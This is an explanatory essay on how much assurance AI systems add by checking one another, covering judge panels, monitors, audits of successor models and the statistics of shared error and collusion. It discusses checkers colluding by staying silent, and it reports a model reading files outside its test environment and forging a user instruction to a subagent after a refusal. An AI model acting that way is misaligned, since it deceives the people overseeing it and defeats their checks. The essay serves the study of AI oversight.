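# How Much Assurance AI Systems Add by Checking One Another

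## How AI systems are used to check one another

AI systems now do much of the checking of other AI systems. A language model can grade another model's answers, review its code, monitor its actions on a computer, or write the tests its developer uses to decide whether to release it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls the practice "a default instrument of AI oversight". A *checker* is a model that gives a verdict on another model's work or behavior. A checker is also a *judge* when its verdict determines an outcome, such as a benchmark score, a reward in training or the winner of an argument. People can be judges too.

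Two AI models can end up checking each other. Suppose a firm has Claude Mythos 5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, write a change to its payment software, and has the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, review and approve the change. The firm trusts Mythos 5.1 partly because Anthropic tested it before release, but Mythos 5 helped with that testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 ran an automated audit in which it put the newer model through simulated situations designed to bring out misconduct and scored what it did. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 read a near-final draft of its written findings on the new model's alignment, as "an experimental source of additional assurance".

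### Why people hand the checking to models

The most obvious reason to have AI systems check one another is the volume of work to review. As Osmani observes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), an experienced engineer used to read code faster than a beginner could write it, so review could keep up without special effort. Coding agents, which are models that write and run software with little supervision, now write code faster than experienced engineers can read it.

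*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Automated review filled most of the gap. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Towards the end of the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, although He and colleagues caution that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects.

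That company does not appear to be an outlier. In a recent survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a reason to treat the figure with caution. A team at OpenAI has gone further. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines of code in which the company's agent, Codex, wrote everything, including the tests and the review comments. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it too, and revises "until all agent reviewers are satisfied". People set the tasks and validate outcomes, but nobody has to read the code, and the agents often merge their own work.

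Cost matters too, but how much a model saves depends on the task. Gorbett and colleagues give the usual argument for using models, that they are cheap, fast and available in quantity while human annotators are not. This holds for a model that grades short answers, but a thorough code review is more expensive. Anthropic's Code Review tool, which has a team of agents review each change, costs $15–25 and takes about 20 minutes per pull request (InfoQ, 2026). An engineer's time for the same 20 minutes probably costs about as much, so the main benefit to the buyer is that the tool is always available.

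People also use AI systems to check work that they could not check unaided. Some of this work is too large for people to read in full. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, it generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts read hundreds of them. Other work is difficult to understand. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated software changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects academic publishing to settle into a state where AI writes the papers and AI reviews them, because AI produces text faster than people can read it.

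### The main schemes

A *panel of judges* uses several models instead of one to assess the same answer and takes the majority or average verdict, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. *Peer prediction* also collects answers from several models, but it needs no answer key because it scores each answer by how much it helps to predict the others.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue against each other before a judge, and the winner gets a reward. The idea is that the judge may recognise a flaw when an opponent points it out, even if the judge could not have found it alone.

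In *cross-examination*, a questioner asks two models, or two copies of one model, about the same matter without letting them confer, then compares their accounts. A false story should be harder to keep consistent than a true one.

In *monitoring*, one model reads the record of what another has done (the commands it ran, the files it opened, and often its written reasoning) and flags anything that looks dangerous or dishonest. It may review an action before it takes effect, in time to block it, or afterwards, when it can only report it.

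In *AI-written evaluations*, models do some or all of the work of devising the situations, playing the user and grading the result. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, people wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions, and models developed each one into a full session and scored it.

### Three shapes of checking

Any of these schemes can vary in how people decide whether to trust the checker. In *one-way checking*, system A checks system B, and B has no part in deciding whether A should be trusted. People can decide that separately by testing A on cases where they already know the *ground truth*, which is the correct answer as established by something other than the models being compared. A laboratory measurement can provide it, as can observing what a program does when run.

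A *chain* forms when a checker is trusted because an earlier model checked it. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to look for episodes of cheating. Mythos 5 then audited the finished model. If Mythos 5.1 audits its own successor, the chain gains a link. The latest model in a long chain may have been checked only once. The earlier checks bear on it indirectly, by giving reason to trust the model that checked it. A fault that an early model does not recognise as a fault can pass down the whole chain if each model approves it in the next.

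In a *closed loop*, or *mutual vouching*, system A approves system B, and B approves A. Two job applicants who write each other's references are in the same position. Both letters may be true, but an employer who doubts both applicants learns little from either letter, because each is only as reliable as the applicant who wrote it.

In practice, loops of AI systems checking one another rarely run without outside checks. Anthropic's experts read some of the transcripts, and outside organisations also tested the model. The discovery that Claude Fable 5.1 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, with more safeguards) had read files outside its test environment came from one of those organisations rather than from Anthropic's own evaluations. Assessing a loop therefore requires working out how much of the confidence comes from the models' verdicts on each other and how much comes from other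 sources.

### Vouching for an answer and vouching for a system

The opening example includes two kinds of approval. Mythos 5.1 approves an answer, in this case a change to the payment software, whereas Mythos 5 approved a system when it gave Mythos 5.1 good marks in the audit.

When an AI system checks another system's code, people can also inspect the code themselves by running it or comparing it with a description of what it should do. The description matters because, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues, an AI reviewer with no outside specification "checks the code against itself, not against intent". A system that checks answers can still be useful without being trustworthy, because people can verify what it reports. For example, an engineer can look at line 40 if the system reports that it divides by zero.

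Vouching for a system means predicting what it will do in new situations, perhaps including some where it would have a reason to behave differently than it did in testing. Tests can cover only a sample of the situations it might face. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well. A developer's mistake in approving a reviewer also spreads further than a reviewer's mistake in approving a single change, because it lets through every bad change the reviewer later misses.

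Evidence that a model's outputs are correct and evidence that the model is trustworthy do not substitute well for each other. A thousand correct patches show that a model can write patches of that sort, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would conceal a fault if it stood to gain by doing so. An entirely honest model still makes mistakes, so its good record does not settle whether a particular answer is right.

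### Shared error and collusion

Suppose the change to the payment software is faulty and Mythos 5.1 approves it anyway. One possibility is *shared error*, in which neither model detected the fault. Perhaps both learned the same wrong idea of how a common library rounds currency, or both read an ambiguous comment in the same way. The other possibility is *collusion*, in which the checker detects the fault but withholds a true report because doing so benefits it or advances a goal it shares with the model that wrote the change. (Here, a model "detects" a fault if its internal processing represents the fault, which can be tested, at least in principle.) Two models that each benefit from quick approvals might collude in this way without ever communicating.

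Both failures produce an approval, so they look the same from the outside, but they need different remedies. A more capable checker, or one with a different training history, may see a fault that the author missed. This does not help against collusion, because the checker has already seen the fault, and a more capable colluder might be better at judging when silence is safe. Changing what a checker gains from an approval might deter collusion, but it will not give the checker knowledge it lacks.

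Some cases are neither, because only one side is concealing something. While monitoring its staff's use of its models, Anthropic found a case in which a subagent, a helper model directed by Fable 5.1, refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. The user had only typed "post". Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with an instruction presented as coming from the user, including a claim that the user had written the comments. An automated safeguard blocked the command. If it had gone through, the new subagent would have been a deceived checker rather than a colluding one. The original subagent's refusal is also an example of one model declining to go along with another.

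Shared error and collusion both break *conditional independence*. Two checkers are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a claim is true, knowing one checker's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. One way to test this is to give one reviewer the faulty changes that another missed. If it catches the same share of them as it does of faulty changes in general, the two are independent in the sense that matters here. If it catches a smaller share, they have blind spots in common. Their rate of agreement doesn't measure independence, because two excellent reviewers agree nearly all the time simply by being right.

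A separate reviewer does not guarantee this kind of independence either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes independence in the structure of the review, in the context the reviewer sees, and in the underlying model. Many multi-agent systems vary the structure and context but run a single model. A fresh copy of the model that has not seen the author's reasoning may avoid a mistake that arose in the author's conversation, but it still shares any mistakes that come from training.

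### A second opinion, or verification?

Skeptics of these arrangements hold that a second model gives only a second opinion, and that verifying a claim means comparing it with something outside the models, by opening the cited document, running the program or taking the measurement. Gorbett and colleagues write that "agreement cannot distinguish joint correctness from shared error". *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes an author and reviewer from one model family as "two samples from the same prior", meaning two draws from a single set of learned expectations. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) argues that layers of checking protect a system when they rarely miss the same errors, and that layers which fail for the same reasons "give little more than one".

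One argument for AI review is that every review system has relied on imperfect reviewers who resemble one another. Scientists in one field learn from the same textbooks and engineers on one team pick up the same habits, yet they still catch each other's errors. On this view, AI review should be compared with what would happen without it, and often nobody would read the work closely. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the firm's pull requests received substantive review comments before it adopted its AI review tool, and 54% do now. In science, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) concludes that most of the points raised only by AI reviewers about a set of papers were correct, but it recommends adding AI reviewers to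 human panels rather than replacing the panels.

Anthropic's tool only raises objections, and approval is "still a human call". Lopopolo's team lets a change go through on the agents' approval. Both positions are right about part of what a checker does. An objection usually points to something a person can inspect, so even a mediocre checker is useful when it objects, but an approval gives a person nothing to inspect. The dispute is over how much the agents' approval should raise anyone's confidence, which depends on how likely they would have been to object if the change had been bad.

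## What a second approval is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the value of a checker's approval based on the chance that it would have objected. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI system produces 1,000 claims, of which 300 are false, and a checker approves 95% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. It therefore approves 665 true claims and 60 false ones. The chance that a randomly chosen claim is false falls from 30% before the check to 60/725, or 8.3%, among the approved claims.

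The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that a claim is true start at 700 to 300, or about 2.3 to 1, and an approval changes them like this:

odds after = odds before × P(approve | true) / P(approve | false)

The ratio here is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so the odds rise to about 11 to 1. The denominator, the share of false claims the checker approves, matters most. Approving every true claim instead of 95% of them would raise the ratio only to 5, while approving 10% of false claims instead of 20% would raise it to 9.5.

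A second checker with the same error rates now looks at the 725 approved claims. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, it approves 12 of the 60 false claims and about 632 of the 665 true ones. The second approval again multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.75, so only 1.9% of the claims approved twice are false.

That step assumed conditional independence. If the two checkers share blind spots, the second will approve more than 20% of the 60 false claims that got past the first. The table shows the results for three levels of error correlation, assuming the correlation is the same for true claims as for false ones.

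| Error correlation | False claims that both approve (of 300) | Share of the first checker's false approvals that the second rejects | Chance that a claim with both approvals is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 80% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 40% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 60 | 0% | 8.3% |

At correlation 0.5, the second approval multiplies the odds by about 1.6 instead of 4.75. At correlation 1, the second checker approves exactly what the first approved, so its approval adds no information.

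Correlation between the checkers affects a second checker's rejection less than its approval. Under the table's assumptions, a claim that the first checker approves and the second rejects has a 59% chance of being false at any correlation below 1. Correlation only makes these splits rarer, with 41 at correlation 0.5 against 81 for independent checkers.

The least certain number in the example is probably the 20%. A developer might measure it on a standard set of errors, but the relevant rate is how often the checker approves the mistakes that the system under review actually makes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring that rate separately, because a checker can have good overall accuracy and still approve too many mistakes. If only 5% of the work is faulty, for example, a checker that approves everything is 95% accurate. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier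 Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, likewise points out that a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss the ones that its own model family tends to make. If the true rate is 50% rather than 20%, one approval leaves an 18% chance that the claim is false. Two approvals leave about an 11% chance even if the checkers are independent, which is worse than a single approval in the original example.

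### How far two checkers' errors overlap

The 36 shared mistakes at correlation 0.5 come from a formula that Gorbett and colleagues use to analyse pairs of models. *False agreement* is the event that two checkers both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on those claims, the rate of false agreement is

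FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, which is 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% in the example. The second term is the additional overlap from shared blind spots, 0.5 × 0.16 = 8%. Together they make 12%, or 36 of the 300 false claims.

False agreement can't exceed min(p₁, p₂), the error rate of the better checker, because both checkers have to make the mistake. It can still vary widely below that limit. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two checkers that accept 10% and 5% of false claims. They jointly accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent and 5% if their errors overlap completely, even though each checker's accuracy is the same in both cases. Unequal error rates also make the correlation harder to interpret. In this example it can't exceed about 0.69, even with complete overlap, so a reported correlation of 0.6 might sound moderate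 but would be close to the worst possible.

A more direct measure is *coverage*, the share of the better checker's errors that the other one exposes by disagreeing:

C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

In the worked example, where the two error rates are equal, coverage is the chance that the second checker would have objected to a false claim that the first let through. The third column of the table shows that coverage is 80% for independent checkers and 40% at a correlation of 0.5.

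The least similar checker isn't necessarily the best choice. Suppose a firm replaces its second checker with a model from another developer, and the error correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but the new model accepts half of all false claims. Chance overlap is now 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%, and correlation adds another 2%, so false agreement is 12%, the same as before. More generally, Gorbett and colleagues point out that increasing diversity can reduce accuracy, and that the correlation term may be so small that a modest cut in it makes little difference. Measuring any of these quantities requires ground truth, which can't be determined from the checkers' scores alone.

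### Adding more checkers

The obvious response to a correlated pair is a bigger panel. Suppose k checkers each give a score, each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average score is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding checkers shrinks the second part of the bracket but leaves ρ where it is. An average of n independent checkers would have variance σ²/n, so setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent checkers that would do the same job, or the panel's *effective votes*:

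effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, two checkers are worth 1.3 independent votes and ten are worth 1.8. Adding more checkers never raises the total above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is worth some smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits on that number "remarkably low". *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine language models and found that it was worth two independent votes. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) describes twelve evaluators trained so alike that their biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it reduces random noise to 0.29 of a single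 evaluator's. A larger panel can therefore look better than it is, because its scores are steadier but almost as biased. Averaging doesn't reduce a *common-mode error*, which is a bias that every evaluator has in full.

A single figure for a whole panel can understate the value of another check in particular cases, though. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that this value may lie in a small, identifiable set of questions. Changing one ballot on a nine-member panel can alter the majority only when the panel splits five to four, so a checker that adds little on average might still be worth consulting on those splits. One existing system has five models vote and, when they split three to two, runs a program that reasons by formal logic.

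Many AI systems use a stricter rule than a majority and release an answer only if every check in a series approves it. Han calculates how much assurance a series of approvals gives when the checks share blind spots. In Han's main example, half of the answers are wrong at the start, each check catches 70% of wrong answers on average, no check ever rejects a correct one, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. A developer who assumed independence would expect about 0.2% of released answers to be wrong after five approvals, but the true figure is 4.7%. After ten approvals, the developer would expect about 0.0006%, but the true figure is 1.8%, roughly 3,000 times higher. The two calculations agree exactly for a single check, so a developer who measures one check correctly can easily miss the error in the estimate for ten.

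The gap arises because errors that survive four checks are disproportionately the ones that fool this sort of checker, so the errors left for the fifth check are harder to catch than those the first check had to find. If there are some errors that none of the checks will ever catch, more approvals won't remove them. If a tenth of the false claims in the opening example were of this kind, 30 of the 730 approved claims would be false, or about 4%, even if the checkers approved every true claim and eventually rejected every other false one.

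Real checkers reject some true claims, so a long run of approvals is itself suspicious. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, consider a police line-up where a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They add a small chance that the line-up is flawed, perhaps because the suspect stands out, in which case 90% of witnesses pick him, guilty or not. The first few witnesses who agree make guilt more likely. After that, further agreement increasingly suggests a flawed line-up, because at a fair one some witness would probably have failed to pick him. If one line-up in 10,000 is flawed, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence of guilt than three. If one in 100 is flawed, the probability never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Gunn and colleagues connect this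 to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges condemned him unanimously.

Han finds something similar when answers must pass several AI checks in a row. If wrong answers that almost always pass are more common than correct ones that do, then after some point each further check makes the surviving answers less reliable, even though the first check helped.

### Two systems that vouch for each other

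The examples so far have assumed that the checkers make mistakes but deserve trust. When systems vouch for each other, whether they deserve trust is in doubt. Call a system *sound* if it is honest and competent enough to rely on. Suppose that systems A and B are both sound with probability 0.80, that exactly one is unsound with probability 0.15, and that both are unsound with probability 0.05. A sound system vouches for a sound one 95% of the time and for an unsound one 20% of the time. An unsound system always vouches. These figures are again only an illustration.

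| | Probability before | Chance that each vouches for the other | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 0.80 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 0.90 |
| Exactly one unsound | 0.15 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Both unsound | 0.05 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.06 |

Mutual approval is good evidence against one-sided failure, because a sound system would usually have refused to approve an unsound one. But it slightly raises the probability of joint failure, because two unsound systems always approve each other, whereas two sound ones sometimes don't. Mutual approval is still useful to someone who only cares about system B, because it lowers the chance that B is unsound from 12.5% to about 8%. However, the share of that risk that comes from joint failure rises from 40% to about 77%.

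The poor result comes mostly from the assumption that an unsound system always vouches. If an unsound system vouched only half the time, mutual approval would cut the probability of joint failure from 5% to 1.7%, and both systems would be sound with probability 0.96. With the other numbers unchanged, mutual approval makes joint failure more likely only if unsound systems vouch more than about 89% of the time. A system that is unsound because its judgment is erratic may well vouch less often than that, and so expose its partner by accident. Two systems that share a blind spot, or a reason to stay silent, may vouch for each other more often.

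Repeating the exchange doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each round produced fresh verdicts, independent of earlier rounds given which systems are sound. The probability that both systems are sound would peak at 92% after two rounds and then fall. After 27 rounds without an objection, it would be about as likely that both are unsound as that both are sound, for the same reason that too many agreeing witnesses suggest a flawed line-up.

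### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied much the same problem in debating *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by supporting one another rather than by resting on a foundation. In a 1946 book, C. I. Lewis considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lewis argued that each report may be weak evidence, but together they make the story probable because each witness could have told so many different false stories. Lewis added that each report needs some credibility to begin with. Even a perfectly coherent novel gives no reason to think its events happened.

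Laurence BonJour rejected that condition in 1985. He claimed that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will establish that they are telling the truth, even if they are known liars.

Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that agreement between witnesses can't create credibility if neither has any alone, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out. The proof assumes that the witnesses are conditionally independent and that a report from either one alone leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. It follows that both reports together leave it unchanged too. A checker with no credibility of its own approves true and false claims equally often, say 60% of each, so its approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.60/0.60 = 1. Independence allows us to multiply the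 odds by each checker's ratio in turn, so even ten such approvals leave the odds unchanged. If instead each checker is even slightly more likely to approve a true claim than a false one, every independent approval raises the odds.

BonJour's view still has some appeal, and Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* uses a case to explain why. Ten suspects are equally likely to be guilty, and the witness sounds worthless because he is as likely to be a habitual liar as a habitual truth-teller. But if he names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 10% to 50%, and a second witness of the same kind who also names Smith raises it to 90%. This happens because a liar has nine innocent people to choose from, so two liars are unlikely to name the same one. For a witness to have no credibility, so that naming Smith left the probability at 10%, he would have to be nine times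 as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

The value of agreement between AI checkers depends partly on what they are asked. Two models that independently calculate the same seven-digit total are probably both right, since there are millions of wrong totals they could have reached. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they were only asked to approve a total, because any two models that miss an error will give the same answer. Matching calculations lose their advantage if both models learned the same mistaken formula.

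Roche uses the ten suspects to defend BonJour. On Roche's reading, a witness without credibility is, for BonJour, one whose report leaves the claim no more likely than not, and the example shows that agreement among such witnesses can be convincing. Olsson objects that this sort of defence gives up what was distinctive about coherentism, because each report already raises the claim's probability before anyone compares it with the others.

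Huemer later decided that his own refutation had failed. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he argues that a coherentist can do without full conditional independence. The second report adds support as long as

P(second approves | first approves, claim true) > P(second approves | first approves, claim false)

At correlation 0.5 in the opening example, these two probabilities are 97.5% and 60%, so that pair satisfies the condition even though the checkers are far from independent. The most useful version of the requirement for AI systems seems to be that the second checker can tell true claims from false ones among those the first has approved.

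Without full independence, two witnesses who are worthless individually can be informative together. Suppose two checkers each approve half of all true claims and half of all false ones, but always give matching verdicts on true claims and opposite verdicts on false ones. Neither is any use alone, yet a claim that both approve is certainly true. So is a claim that both reject, which is a problem for the coherentist. Huemer avoids this by redefining a worthless witness as one whose report makes no difference when the other witness doesn't back it up. He shows that coherentism is then consistent with probability theory, although he still doesn't find it plausible. It is hard to see why two AI models would make errors in such a convenient pattern, so in practice each checker needs some credibility of its own and enough independence for its verdict to add to the other's. Ted Poston replies more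 radically that the whole difficulty comes from modelling coherence with probabilities instead of with explanation.

The degree of agreement between witnesses isn't a reliable guide to truth, even when they are credible and independent. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003, and Olsson proved in a different way in 2005, that no measure of coherence always ranks the more probable set of reports higher, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses two sets of three reports, one more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other if they are fairly reliable. So we can't tell how likely several AI verdicts are to be right from a score for how well they fit together, unless we also know how reliable the checkers are.

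Huemer questions these proofs' premise that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. If two witnesses each assert something, their reports have the same content as those of one witness who asserts it twice, but only the two witnesses corroborate each other. Asking one model the same question twice is more like hearing from one witness twice.

### Majority votes

The hope that a panel of AI judges will outperform its members comes largely from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If votes are independent and every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine.

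Voters who never confer can still cast correlated votes because they may rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Language models' votes are also correlated. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed on an item, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

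The harm correlation does depends on its source. In one classic model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Suppose the leader is right 70% of the time, as is each voter who judges independently. If voters copy the leader 20% of the time, each voter is still right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% when the leader is wrong, so the majority of a large enough panel will be right. If they copy the leader 40% of the time, that probability falls to 42%, and the majority of a large panel will be wrong whenever the leader is. The probability drops below 50% when voters copy the leader more than about 29% of the time. A panel can therefore have some correlation and still have a reliable majority, which cannot be seen from the number of effective votes.

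More generally, some cases mislead nearly everyone. Suppose a code comment gives the wrong rule for rounding currency, and each reviewer who reads it has only a 40% chance of spotting the fault. The reviewers may be independent given the comment, but a majority of nine will spot the fault only 27% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer alone. Across many cases, including easier ones, a larger panel can still be better on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace Condorcet's conclusion with a more modest one, that large groups are "fallible but better than small groups". The encyclopedia's version of their theorem assumes that voters are more often competent than not. As the group grows, the majority's reliability approaches the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way, plus half of the cases in which it points neither way. If the evidence is misleading in one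 case out of ten and helpful in the rest, the limit is 90%, and only better evidence can raise it.

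## How often models make the same mistakes

Software engineers measured this kind of overlap decades before language models existed. In the 1980s, designers of safety-critical systems were interested in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of their outputs. In theory, this makes the system far more reliable if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, each working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

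Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. In a companion paper, Knight and Leveson found that a majority vote of three programs still failed about 19 times less often than the average single program. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

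Some of the joint failures came from several students making the same slip. Others came from unrelated mistakes, in different parts of the program, that happened to surface on the same awkward inputs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation of this in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. The chance that one version fails on a random input is the average of θ. The chance that two separately written versions both fail is the average of θ², which equals

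P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which programs would fail together if their failures were independent, and the second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs written by people who never meet will therefore fail together more often than chance predicts, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

The same applies to AI checkers, even if they share no training. Suppose a fifth of false claims are subtle and fool any given checker 80% of the time, while the rest fool it 5% of the time. Each checker then approves 20% of false claims overall, as in the earlier worked example. If two checkers' errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both, but here 13% do, which is an error correlation of 0.56.

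Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions written by different methods. How often two such versions fail together depends on whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. If the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, the versions can fail together less often than independent ones would. This is the theoretical case for pairing checkers of different kinds, but it doesn't establish whether language models from two companies are different enough to benefit.

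### Measurements on language models

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models, none newer than late 2024. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. On the first leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on an average of 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. On the second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

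Part of that excess probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The overlap also depended on the models, with more accurate ones agreeing more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models coming from the same company and, where they had the data, having the same architecture and similar sizes.

Goel, Struber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), working mostly with open models from 2024. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, mistakes were more similar among the more capable ones. Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers. The judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes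 resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

For checkers that only approve or reject, the important measure is how often two of them err on the same items. Kohli measured this for the panel of nine models that was worth about two independent votes. The models came from seven companies and ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. They classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer.

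The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, which made the panel of nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but chose different wrong answers. Rewording the prompt or reordering the options made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72% to 69%.

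A larger and newer panel did no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models from ten providers, including some from 2025 and mid-2026 models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The test items were 1,000 from each of the three datasets Kohli used. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the accuracy of the majority vote, then of the best single judge.

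| Task | Effective votes, 9 judges | Majority / best judge | Effective votes, 32 judges | Majority / best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 2.18 | 72.0% / 71.8% | 1.97 | 68.6% / 72.0% |
| SNLI: the same question, with other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% / 84.2% | 2.23 | 86.5% / 85.3% |
| AlphaNLI: which of two explanations is likelier? | 2.48 | 88.7% / 91.2% | 2.00 | 93.0% / 93.5% |

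The figures for the 32 judges imply average error correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the nine judges. Several of the 32 come from the same provider, which may explain some of the difference, but these figures give no evidence that newer models err more independently. Neither panel includes the strongest models of late 2026.

A weakness of both studies is that they treat the majority opinion of annotators as ground truth, even though people disagree about many of these items. A model's "mistake" may be a defensible reading that most annotators did not share. Kohli's results on easier items, where at least 80% of annotators agreed, partly address this. The nine judges still supplied only 2.67 effective votes on those items. Li and colleagues instead measured how closely the panel's split of votes matched the split among people. By that standard, 32 models did as well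 as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same sort could never raise this number above about 4.

The highest reported correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (all from around 2024) on estimating the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the figure. Taken at face value, this correlation makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

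The correlation probably overstates how much the models' errors overlap, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models' forecasts are compared with the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, even though they share only a lack of knowledge. Human forecasters who answer the same question are also compared with the same outcome, and Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between them. That suggests the models have more in common than people do, but the comparison would be stronger if the people had answered the same questions as the models.

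### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All these measurements require known correct answers, which users of AI checkers often lack for the work they most want checked. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that can prove some shared errors without them. They show a model a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one claim is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on the two models' rate of false agreement.

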